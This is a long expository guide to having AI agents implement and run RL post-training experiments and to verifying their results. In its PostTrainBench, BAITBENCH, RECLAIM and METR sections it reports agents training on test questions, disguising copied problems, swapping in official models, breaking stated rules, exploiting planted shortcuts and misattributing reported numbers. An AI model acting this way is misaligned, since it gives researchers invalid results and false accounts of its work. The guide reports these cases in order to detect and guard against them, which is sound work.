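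Other kinds of reward hacking affect the curves differently. If the scorer favors confident wording, for example, length may hardly change. If several curves change at once, the researcher should look at the answers, but reward hacking can also occur without such a change. If the independent check has the same weakness as the scorer, all three scores in the table will rise and nothing will look wrong. At every evaluation, the agent should save the 20 answers with the highest reward and 20 chosen at random, and the researcher should read some of them.

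### From the OAPL paper to a running experiment

In the last part of its walkthrough, NVIDIA gave Codex the paper by Ritter and colleagues and asked it, in one prompt with a ten-hour budget, to implement the method, test it, write documentation and start training. The method, OAPL, is designed for training in which the generation program keeps producing answers while the policy changes. This is faster, but the answers then come from an older version of the policy. Systems based on GRPO usually correct for the difference, whereas OAPL includes the older version in its calculation.

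The algorithm copies the policy's weights to the generation program, which produces a group of answers to each question. It trains the policy on these answers for a fixed number of updates, 50 in the mathematics experiments. It then copies the new weights, discards the old answers and starts again. For each answer with reward r, training reduces

(β ln(π / π_gen) − (r − V))²

Here π is the answer's probability under the current policy, and π_gen is its probability under the version that generated it. V is a kind of average of the group's rewards:

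V = β ln(mean of exp(r / β))

An answer with a reward above V should become more probable than it was when the older version generated it, and one with a reward below V should become less probable. β controls how much these probabilities change. It also affects V, which approaches the group's mean reward when β is very large and its highest reward when β is very small.

The equation contains a single β, but Ritter and colleagues used two different values in their experiments, 1 for calculating V and 0.001 for the rest. With eight answers, one of them correct, this choice changes the advantages r − V considerably:

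| β used to calculate V | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, as in the experiments | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| 0.001, if one value serves both purposes | 0.002 | −0.998 |

An agent that implemented the equation exactly and took β = 0.001 from the table of settings would give the correct answer almost no credit. The paper explains the two values in its description of the experiments, but its appendix also uses β₁ and β₂ for two unrelated optimizer settings, which makes it easy to make a mistake. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) confirms that the implementation departs from the theory in this way, and reports a variant that is more stable when the generating policy is further behind. NVIDIA does not say which values Codex used.

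The two experiments overlap only partly:

| | Ritter and colleagues | NVIDIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Compared with | GRPO, corrected for the probability gap | DAPO |
| Runs | Three per method | One comparison |
| Accuracy | Higher than GRPO on three sets of competition problems | Higher than DAPO after fewer training steps |
| Entropy | Held up with OAPL, collapsed with GRPO | Not discussed |
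| Length | Not discussed | OAPL used many more tokens |

NVIDIA calls its result consistent with the paper's main claim, which is fair as far as accuracy goes. But the text gives no scores, and one comparison on a different model can't show how large or reliable the advantage is. Ritter and colleagues also claim that training stays stable when the generating policy is 100 updates behind in mathematics and about 400 behind in programming, but NVIDIA reports nothing about either setting.

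The extra tokens could weaken the claim that OAPL is more efficient. Ritter and colleagues matched DeepCoder, a published programming model, with about 200,000 generated answers, compared with 650,000 in DeepCoder's own training. They counted answers rather than tokens, though they adjusted for DeepCoder's shorter length limit early in training. If OAPL's answers are longer, it saves less computing time than the number of answers suggests. NVIDIA's experiment used another model and task, so the extra tokens seen there may not occur in the DeepCoder comparison.

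The walkthrough therefore shows that an agent can turn a recent paper into training code that runs and seems to improve the model. NVIDIA acknowledges that its single prompt was deliberately demanding. It recommends that a person review the plan before the agent writes code, and review the code and tests before a long run. It also suggests comparing two separate implementations.

NVIDIA names four failures to watch for:

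- After a long session, the agent may forget its objective or stopping rules because the harness has compacted the conversation.
- Logs, datasets and saved models end up scattered across the disk unless the agent has explicit instructions.
- A follow-up question from the researcher can derail the session and end it early.
- The agent can get stuck in a series of runs that are too small to be informative.

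To avoid the third problem, the researcher can put questions to a second agent that can only read the logs.

### What agents do with ten hours and one GPU

NVIDIA chose which sessions to describe, so its examples can't show how often agents train models successfully. *PostTrainBench*, by Rank and colleagues, is better evidence. It paired each of four small models with each of seven tests, for 28 pairs in total. For each pair, the agent had ten hours on one H100, with unrestricted internet access, to improve the model's score on the test. It received no starter code or training data. The rules prohibited training on the test questions, changing the evaluation and substituting another model.

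The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own training had produced smaller gains.

| System | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained models, standard prompt | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Untrained models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
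| GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the best agent | 23.2% |
| Developers' official versions of the same models | 51.1% |

The best agent tripled the untrained models' score of 7.5%, but most of that gain was available without training. The untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt included worked examples and left out the chat formatting used in the official test. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and put answers in the right format. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the 7.5% score would greatly overestimate what it had learned.

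On narrow tasks, agents sometimes beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version. Google had trained its model for general use, while the agent worked only on this test. In several other runs, the same agent trained on BFCL's test questions. The 89% run passed a check for this, so its score can be trusted only as far as that check is reliable.

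In *PostTrainBench*, every agent relied mainly on supervised training. Only Claude models used GRPO, always as a second stage: Sonnet 4.6 in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Starting with supervised training makes sense when a model solves almost none of the questions, because GRPO would have few groups with both correct and incorrect answers to learn from. Because agents rarely chose reinforcement learning, their scores are weak evidence about whether they can manage it.

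Most agents also stopped before their time ran out. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped well before 10 hours. Within each harness, agents that worked longer tended to score higher, although Opus 4.5 improved little after five hours.

### Shortcuts in PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues had another model inspect each run's code for shortcuts, and they assigned the untrained model's score to any run it flagged. In the later runs, the inspecting model found 23 cases of training on test material, across five agents. Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, had 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

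Some shortcuts were easy to recognize. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times in its training data, explaining in a code comment that this was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted the official version instead. Others were harder to detect. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and added "_custom" to the function names. It also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test, which a careful person could have done by accident.

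Training curves do not reveal these shortcuts. A model trained on the test questions shows steadily rising accuracy on them, which is what the researcher hopes to see.

Newer agents have not solved the problem. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Opus 4.6 for its experiments after the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave highly variable results or trained on test data in preliminary runs.

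### Later scores

The best score on *PostTrainBench* has risen since March 2026. The best agent scored 27.9%, according to the abstract of the ICML 2026 version. In June, *ANDES* (2026) reported 33.4% for its system, which helps agents create training data, and 28.6% for Opus 4.7. The official models' score was still much higher, at 51.1%.

Newer figures may not be comparable with these because papers use different versions of the benchmark. *RSI-Prime* (2026) uses version 1.2, which leaves out BFCL, one of the original seven tests. Opus 4.6 gained more on BFCL than on any other test, from 1.5% to 75.9%. With version 1.2's test weights, its original results would average about 18.9% instead of 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) still uses all seven tests.

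### Agents seldom change their plan

*PostTrainBench* also shows how agents react to disappointing results. Lim and colleagues examined 1,338 of its sessions and found no verifiable training run in about a third of them. In the rest, the agent changed its training method, data source or sequence of stages from one training run to the next in 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). Otherwise it adjusted details such as the learning rate. Whatever the task, Claude Code usually began by training all of a model's parameters, while Codex usually began by training a small added set.

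Lim and colleagues then tried to help Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave it a journal for plans and results, a library of training advice, and a second agent that diagnosed saved models. With this help, the agent closed 75% of the gap between the untrained and official models on three tests, compared with 49% without it. Removing only the journal lowered the average score from 48.6% to 43.1%.

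The help made the agent better at carrying out its plan, but the agent still did not change the plan. It accepted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details and rejected all 21 suggestions to change strategy. On the programming test, the journal recorded that supervised training had stopped helping, and the second agent repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning. The first agent wrote a reinforcement learning script but never ran it.

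Lim and colleagues made two copies of a session at the same point, with the same time remaining. In one, the agent continued on its own, and in the other, a person told it to switch strategy. The copy that received the instruction scored higher on all three tests, by up to 17 points. The study covers only one small model, but it suggests that a researcher's time is better spent reviewing the strategy halfway through than suggesting learning rates.

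### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In both the walkthrough and Lim's experiments, agents run one experiment after another. Andrej Karpathy's open-source project *autoresearch* popularized this approach. A reference in *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) describes it as agents automatically running research on nanochat, a single-GPU training program. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a similar loop. The agent reads the history of earlier experiments, edits the training script, runs it and checks the score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

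This loop works best when runs are short and one number measures success. In reinforcement learning, runs are long and scores depend heavily on the seed, so the loop can keep changes that did nothing. Suppose an agent tries 20 changes that have no effect, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will be about 1.9 points above the average by luck alone, and the agent will record this as an improvement and build on it. Before keeping a change, the agent should rerun the versions with and without it on new seeds. In *Large Discovery Models*, the agent's loop reached a point where further gains required repeated runs.

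### Computing time wasted on the same bugs

Au, Acherjee and colleagues measured another weakness of these loops in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, a study for the language modeling conference COLM 2026. They ran two agent systems, both using GPT-5-mini, on nine prediction tasks with tabular data. Each system made ten attempts at each task, with two hours on 22 processor cores.

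The agents explored several versions of a program in parallel but did not pass information about crashes from one version to the others. In AIDE, one such system, 46% of all steps hit a bug that the same attempt had already encountered. Au and colleagues gave the agent a shared list of errors and working repairs before it wrote any code, which cut repeated bugs to 7.8% of steps. The number of attempts that ended without a valid result fell from 17 of 90 to zero, and the number of top results rose from 22 to 38.

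They also stopped any branch that timed out or produced an empty log, instead of retrying it. In another experiment, when an error recurred, the agent returned to the point where it had first appeared and used the results so far to choose another branch. With this way of choosing branches, the number of attempts without a result fell from 33 to 15 out of 90.

These tasks did not involve reinforcement learning, and current agents use stronger models than GPT-5-mini, so the percentages probably don't apply to a GRPO experiment. The cause of the repeated bugs still applies, because a library that rejects a setting will reject it in every run. A repeated bug also wastes more GPU time when each run takes hours.

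### Rules for stopping

A training run should stop automatically when a fault makes further computing useless. Such faults include a loss that is no longer a number, a probability gap several times its value in the short run, and a log that has not changed for much longer than an update normally takes. A separate program should watch for these faults, because the agent may be waiting for a response or may have ended its session. The spending cap in the cloud account is the last safeguard.

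The run should pause if held-out accuracy falls at two evaluations in a row while reward rises, or if fewer than a fifth of the groups have mixed rewards. In either case, the researcher should read some of the model's answers before training continues. These thresholds are judgement calls, and the short run shows what values are normal. If the same error occurs twice, the agent should find its cause before launching anything else.

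A good score is not a reason to stop a run early. Accuracy fluctuates between evaluations, so a run stopped at its highest score will look better than one that reaches its planned end. Ritter and colleagues, for example, reported the best of four saved versions of their programming model. A researcher who wants to use the best saved version has to choose the version of the comparison method in the same way.

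### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run from which training can continue. It should contain the policy's weights and the running averages that the optimizer keeps for every parameter, because without those averages the first updates after a restart behave differently. It should also contain the position in the training data, the state of the random number generator, the settings and the exact version of the code.

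For OAPL, the checkpoint has to include the older weights in the generation program and the answers not yet used. If the run restarted with the current weights in both the trainer and the generation program, it would compare the stored answers with the wrong version of the policy.

A crash destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, which is half an hour on average if the run saves one every hour. A complete checkpoint for a model with 1.7 billion parameters takes roughly 20 GB, since each parameter needs about 12 bytes for its value and the optimizer's running averages. The agent can keep the latest two complete checkpoints, in case one is damaged, and save only the weights at each evaluation. It should also check the free disk space before starting the full run.

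### Written memory

An agent needs written notes because a long run outlasts the agent's context window. In one *PostTrainBench* session, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. At around seven hours, after several failed training attempts, it used them to generate data anyway, without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the context.

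NVIDIA's agent kept a session diary with its goal, decisions, important files and progress, and a separate ledger of experiments. An agent should read notes like these at the start of every session, after each compaction and before each launch. The notes should begin with any prohibitions, in their original wording. The ledger should cover every run, including those that failed, and give the reason for the run, its settings, its result and the location of its logs.

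Notes on a failure have to include its cause. When Au and colleagues pushed ML-Master, the second system they tested, to tune its settings, its memory recorded that a version had crashed but not why, so the agent kept trying variations of the same broken approach.

Notes alone will not make an agent abandon a failing plan, as the unused reinforcement learning script showed. Before the run starts, the researcher can add an explicit instruction to the plan, such as "If two supervised runs in a row gain less than one point on the held-out questions, stop and start the GRPO script." The researcher can then check the ledger to see whether the agent followed it.

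## Checking that the reported number came from a valid run

When the agent finishes, it writes a report that gives the target result and usually states whether it matches the paper. The researcher should check this report, since agents in *RECLAIM* claimed 128 successes and the grader confirmed 73. A valid number comes from the experiment in the brief, run with the specified settings, data and weights, and scored by the agreed program.

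AI agents report real numbers from the wrong place more often than they invent numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that nine AI agents had written about fifteen open research problems, and checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, one agent reported 0.1000 as the result for part of its model. That value occurred 24 times in its files, and the closest match was a configuration setting. Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor test, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

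### Six checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The researcher needs a record that links the reported number to the code, data, settings and run that produced it. The checks below establish that link, starting with the ones that take minutes. If the number fails an early check, the later ones are unnecessary.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the log line behind the number | A number with no source, or from another run or metric | A wrong value that a faulty scorer logged |
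| Recompute the metric from saved outputs | Skipped questions, arithmetic mistakes, an altered scorer | Outputs from the wrong model |
| Compare the executed settings with the brief | A shorter run, another seed, an easier method | A setting that the program prints but never uses |
| Search the training data for test questions | Copied questions | Reworded questions, and any the starting model had already seen |
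| Confirm which weights the scorer loaded | A score from the untrained model, another run or an official release | Invalid training that produced the right file |
| Rerun from a clean copy | Dependence on leftover files or unrecorded edits | A mistake in the code, which the rerun repeats |

For the first check, the log line has to show the run, the metric and the training round as well as the value. Suppose the agent reports a mean entropy for each seed in the Clip-Higher experiment. If the values come from rounds 41 to 60, they are real but don't match the brief, which specified the last 20 of 100 rounds. The researcher should also look at the scheduler's list of jobs. If the agent started nine full runs and reported six, it has to explain the other three, because it may have replaced runs that gave unwelcome results.

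To recompute a metric, you need the saved answers and an untouched copy of the scorer. Suppose the agent reports 61.0% accuracy on the 1,000 held-out questions. The saved file contains 573 correct answers, but the agent left out 60 answers that had reached the length limit and divided by 940. Over all 1,000 questions, the accuracy is 57.3%. The brief allows a drop of only two points, so this mistake could reverse the conclusion.

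The settings to compare are the ones the program printed when it started, because defaults and command-line options can override the settings file. Even then, the program may not use the values it prints. The released script in *RECLAIM* that accepted a gamma of 0.9 but used 0.5 would have passed this check. It therefore helps to log evidence that a setting had an effect. In the Clip-Higher runs, that could be the share of tokens affected by the upper limit. If that share is zero throughout, the experiment did not test the limit.

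A search for test questions in the training data should begin with exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and then look for long shared phrases. This will miss questions reworded by the agent. In *PostTrainBench*, for example, agents disguised copied problems by renaming functions. A language model can compare questions by meaning, but this takes longer and produces false alarms. Another option is to score the policy on new questions written after training. If the gain disappears, the policy may have memorized the old ones.

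To confirm that the score came from the trained weights, compare file hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents that change if the contents change. The training job should record the hash of the final weights file. The scoring job then calculates the hash of the file it loads, which should match the recorded one and differ from the starting model's. If the agent trained only a small added set of weights, the scorer has to load them along with the starting model, or it will measure the untrained model.

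For the last check, the agent should supply one command that regenerates the number on a fresh machine from only the recorded code and data. Salunkhe and colleagues required such a command in every report. Rescoring a saved policy takes minutes, but retraining one Clip-Higher policy takes about 28 GPU-hours, or $56 at the price used earlier, so the researcher might retrain only when a decision depends on the result. The new score will rarely match exactly, so the researcher should compare the difference with the variation between seeds.

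All six checks depend on accurate records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang et al., 2026), a survey of systems that automate research, found mature tools for recording provenance, but none that forces an agent to leave a complete and faithful record. The agents in *RECLAIM* could rewrite the harness's log of their commands, and nothing would have detected the change. It is safer for the scheduler and scoring job to write their logs to storage that the agent can read but not edit.

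### Shortcuts that agents could have ignored

Agents take invalid shortcuts even when an honest solution is available. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by planting shortcuts in three small prediction tasks. In each task, the agent received a table of training data and a public test set, and had to write a program that scored as well as possible on that test. In two tasks, the training and test data overlapped, so a program could partly look up the answers, but the data also contained a real pattern it could learn. In the third, the labels were random, and the honest conclusion was that no program could do better than guessing.

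The researchers then scored each program on hidden data without the overlap, where the shortcut no longer helped. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged whether the final program depended on a shortcut. Each of the seven agents had 180 runs, and in half of those runs the instructions told the agent not to rely on leaks, duplicates or other features that would make the public score misleading.

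| Agent | All runs | Without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

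Kimi K2.5's low shortcut rate is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. In the runs that recorded experiments, it used a shortcut 46.8% of the time.

The percentages without the rule are hard to interpret. Without it, the instructions prohibited using the test answers directly but not exploiting the overlap, so an agent told to get the best score might reasonably think that exploiting it was allowed. The judges also counted programs that had come to depend on the overlap through ordinary tuning, so the rates don't measure intent. The 54.0% with the rule is stronger evidence of a problem, because the rule explicitly required agents to discard any gain from this kind of overlap.

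The rule lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points, and most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4. In many other runs, the rule changed what the agent wrote about the shortcut but not what it submitted. In matched runs where an agent used a shortcut both with and without the rule, it openly questioned the method's validity 9.7% of the time without the rule and 26.5% of the time with it.

Prasad and colleagues also asked agents in some runs to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure and give a reason. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, agents used a shortcut in 56.3% of those with this requirement and 55.6% of those without it. In an earlier trial on a different task, asking Claude Opus 4.6 to keep a log had reduced cheating from two of three runs to none of three. Six runs are too few to trust, and shortcut rates were still high in the main experiment, where every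 agent was told to keep a log.

The amount of data made a larger difference. Agents used shortcuts in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows and 47.9% with 100,000, possibly because legitimate patterns are easier to learn from more data. The rate did not fall on the task where rows from the same source appeared in both training and test data. The type of task mattered most. Agents used shortcuts in 82.5% of runs on the shared-source task and 72.5% on the one with near-copies, but only 16.3% on the one with random labels.

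These percentages can't predict how often an agent will cheat in an ordinary reproduction, because the tasks were artificial, every one contained a shortcut, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. The experiment does show that an instruction is a weak safeguard, and it suggests that checking accuracy on hidden data is a better one. On the task with random labels, the programs that the judges flagged lost a median of 25 percentage points of accuracy on the hidden data, compared with half a point for the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but a researcher can measure the loss without a judge. The hidden data should come from different sources than the training data, because the shortcut will still work if both contain the same overlap.

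The agents' own notes are also worth reading. In 59% of the runs that both judges flagged, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned the method. It often presented the shortcut as a successful technique. A researcher who searches the notes for words such as "duplicate", "overlap" and "leak" may find the problem before running any check.

### How the scoring of cheating changes the result

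An evaluator who finds that a model took a shortcut still has to decide how to count the attempt. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, showed how much this decision can matter in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts exploiting faults in the test environment and using prohibited strategies as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

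| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

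Suppose an agent attempts to reproduce ten papers. It reproduces four honestly, gets three numbers through shortcuts and fails on three. Its success rate is 40% if the shortcuts count as failures, 57% if the researcher excludes those three papers, and 70% if nobody notices the shortcuts. The 40% figure is the useful one for a researcher who needs valid results. The report should also give the number of shortcuts, because a paper on which the agent cheated may be worth another attempt.

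### A record for every claim

The researcher can make these checks easier by requiring the agent to collect the evidence as it works. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a workflow for this called Paper-replication, which consists of instructions and scripts for agents such as Codex or Claude Code.

The agent first reads the paper and records each computational claim as a target. For each target, it notes where the claim appears, which part of the method the claim depends on, what output to produce, and what will count as a match. It is supposed to decide what counts as a match before judging the output. It then works on one target at a time. A run recorder saves each command, its start and finish times, any errors, and hashes of the files it produced. Failed runs stay in the record.

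A target counts as matched only when its output is linked to a successful run, the code and settings, a comparison with the paper, and a place in the final report. Scripts check these links and reject direct copies of the paper's figures. The job is complete when every target is matched, none is still in progress, and the final report exists. If the agent stops before then, even if it says it has finished, a prepared message tells it to reopen the files and continue.

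Hans and Bilionis tested the workflow with GPT-5.4 in Codex on four papers about using machine learning to solve or discover physical equations. They ran it three times on each paper, without access to the papers' original code. All 12 runs finished, taking between 1.2 and 13 hours each, and all 158 targets matched.

The completion rate was perfect, but the runs varied a lot. On one paper, two runs recorded eight targets and the third recorded 25, because it counted each panel of a figure as a separate claim. On another, three runs of an experiment to recover a coefficient of an equation had errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. The standard of evidence also varied between runs. For one paper, all three used the same type of acceptance rule on only five of 11 claims. Sometimes one run required a numerical match where another accepted a similar overall pattern.

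The researchers separately checked 39 numerical results against fixed thresholds based on the accuracy reported in the papers. Two results missed their thresholds, one with an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1% and the other with an error of 16.4% against 10%. The workflow had marked both as matched because they satisfied rules that the agent had written for itself.

A fully matched record therefore doesn't prove that the agent chose the right claims or demanded enough evidence for them. Nor does it prove that the agent rebuilt the original method, because a different implementation might give a similar result. The hash check finds exact copies of a figure but may miss an altered copy. The study also had no comparison runs without the workflow, so it can't show how much the workflow improved the results. Still, the records made it possible to find the two weak matches. A researcher who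 adopts the workflow can remove its main weakness by writing the targets and acceptance rules in the brief and leaving only the record-keeping to the agent.

### A second model as auditor

Reading all this evidence takes time, so researchers increasingly give the first pass to a second model. This auditor receives the brief, the agent's report and a read-only copy of the files, and runs the quicker checks. The grader in *RECLAIM* worked this way, and could also write its own scoring scripts to recompute a metric when the logs were inconclusive. It never reran an experiment, so it could not detect when a number depended on something missing from the files.

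The F1 score of 0.82 for *RECLAIM*'s auditor comes from this formula:

F1 = 2 × valid runs passed / (all runs passed + all valid runs)

An F1 of about 0.8 can describe very different auditors. Suppose people would judge 20 of 100 runs valid, close to the 18% that passed in *RECLAIM*. These three invented auditors have nearly the same score:

| Auditor | Valid runs passed | Invalid runs passed | Valid runs rejected | F1 |
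| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Lenient | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Strict | 14 | 0 | 6 | 0.82 |

The balanced auditor gives the right verdict on 92 of the 100 runs, but one in five of the results it passes is invalid. For the lenient auditor, it is one in three. The strict auditor passes no invalid results but rejects six valid ones. Researchers need to know both kinds of error to choose an auditor, and those who plan to build on the results that pass should prefer the strict one.

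Performance also depends on how many runs are valid. If only five of the 100 runs were valid, the balanced auditor would pass about four of them. At the same error rate, it would also pass about five of the 95 invalid runs, so more than half of its approvals would be wrong. An F1 score measured on easy papers may therefore overstate the auditor's performance on hard ones.

Other studies scored judges on different tasks. The judge in *PaperBench* had an F1 of 0.83 on individual checklist items, which doesn't show how often it was right about a whole reproduction. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a test of research plans written by models, the best judge reached 0.937. Every judge in that test was too lenient, wrongly passing more items than it wrongly rejected.

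An auditor may also miss the same errors as the first agent, just as two agents that learned from the same public code may write the same mistake. If the auditor reads the agent's explanation before the evidence, it may accept the agent's interpretation. Using a model from another company helps only if the two models make different mistakes. In *BAITBENCH*, the Claude and GPT judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and neither was significantly more lenient towards agents from its own family. But when people reviewed 23 cases on which the two judges agreed, they agreed with the judges in only 18. Agreement between two auditors is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although the judges' ordinary error rate is probably lower than in this sample because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

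Changing the auditor can change the pass rate considerably. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from a benchmark whose judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed 21 of 135 on research integrity. Eleven of those 21 came from an agent that also used GPT-6 Astra. For a sample of 30 papers, the researchers repeated the grading with Claude Opus 5.5 in a different harness, using the same instructions and criteria. It ranked the groups of agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. This gives no clear sign that GPT-6 Astra favored papers from the agent that used it, but both pass rates depend on the auditor as well as the agents.

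An ordinary program can do part of the auditor's work without a model's judgement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that looks for each reported number in the result files and compares the words around it with the description in the paper. It then tries slightly different numbers, and certifies the match only if none of them fits the files as well as the reported one. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%).

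However, the program could certify only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable when a person looked. An uncertified number therefore needs a closer look but is not evidence of misconduct. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human reviewers, found more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones as the program did. The researchers recommend using both. The program can settle the clear cases, and the model can find likely evidence for the remaining numbers for a person to review.

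Auditors are more accurate when the evidence is well organized. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took 50 claims from each of three research agents and inflated the results in 25 of them. Auditors were more accurate on the agent that linked each claim to its evidence in a single record than on the two whose evidence was spread across separate files or experiments.

A researcher can use the same method to test an auditor before relying on it. After checking one report by hand, the researcher makes a copy and changes ten of its numbers, some to invented values and some to real values from the wrong run. The researcher then counts how many of the changes the auditor finds. The auditor should also check the original report, because an auditor that rejects every number would find all ten changes.

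## Judging whether the result supports the paper's claim

A valid score does not always support the paper's claim. The improvement may be small enough to be due to chance, or something other than the proposed method may have caused it. The researcher has to estimate how much the score varies by chance and what score the same model would have reached without the method.

### Where chance enters

Chance affects a score in three ways. The training seed changes the order of the questions and the answers that the policy samples during training, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different policies. During testing, a policy may solve a question on one attempt and miss it on the next. The test also contains only a small selection of the questions its writers could have asked.

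Take an invented example in which a policy solves 40% of a 30-question test, with one answer per question. The standard error measures how far such a score typically lies from the policy's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Here it is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089, or about 9 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 58%.

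Sampling more answers per question removes only part of this uncertainty. Suppose the policy solves ten of the questions 90% of the time, ten of them 30% of the time, and ten never. The sampling of answers then contributes a standard error of 5.8 points and the choice of questions contributes 6.8, for a total of 8.9 (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the policy answers every question 32 times, as in *DAPO*, sampling contributes only 1.0 point, but the choice of questions still contributes 6.8.

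The choice of questions matters less when two policies are tested on the same ones, since an easy set helps both. The comparison then depends on the questions that only one policy solves. Suppose that on a 30-question test, the trained policy solves five questions that the baseline misses, and misses two that the baseline solves. This is a gain of 10 points, but two equally good policies that differed on seven questions would split them at least this unevenly 45% of the time. Even a policy that loses no questions has to gain six, or 20 points, before that probability falls below 5%. A 30-question test with one answer per question therefore can't confirm a gain of 5 or 10 points.

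*CircuitLens* (2026) applies this comparison, known as McNemar's test, to two ways of selecting training questions. On GSM8K, one policy solved 38 more problems than the other, a difference that chance would produce about three times in 10,000. As the paper points out, the test covers a single pair of runs. The result is good evidence that one trained policy is better than the other, but training both again with new seeds might reverse which one is better.

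### How many training runs a claim needs

To compare two methods, the researcher has to train several policies with each. In another invented example, there are three seeds per method, and the scores for each method have a standard deviation of 2 points. With n seeds per method and standard deviation s, the 95% interval on the difference between the averages is plus or minus

t × s × √(2/n)

With three seeds per method and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 × 2 × √(2/3) = 4.5 points on either side of the measured difference. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because three runs per method give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the new method scores 3 points higher on average, the interval for its true effect runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 7.5.

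| Seeds per method | 95% interval on the difference | True gain that the experiment would detect 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | ±4.5 points | 6.1 points |
| 5 | ±2.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 10 | ±1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 17 | ±1.4 points | 2.0 points |

The values in the last column are larger than the interval because, if a method's true gain were 4.5 points, about half of experiments would measure a smaller gain.

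If *DAPO*'s scores varied this much between seeds, three seeds per method would easily confirm its 20-point lead over GRPO and would usually confirm the 8-point gain from dynamic sampling. Confirming the 2-point gain from Clip-Higher would take 17 seeds per method, or 34 runs. Even with the small model in the Clip-Higher brief, those runs would use 952 GPU-hours and cost about $1,900.

If the clipping limit had no effect, entropy would still be higher for all three seeds by chance one time in eight, so most of the evidence comes from the brief's requirement of a 50% increase. The accuracy check can detect only a large loss, because a two-point drop is well within the interval.

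The spread between seeds depends on the model and task, so it has to be measured. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with three seeds. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. With a standard deviation of 1.0 and three seeds per method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two methods is ±2.3 points.

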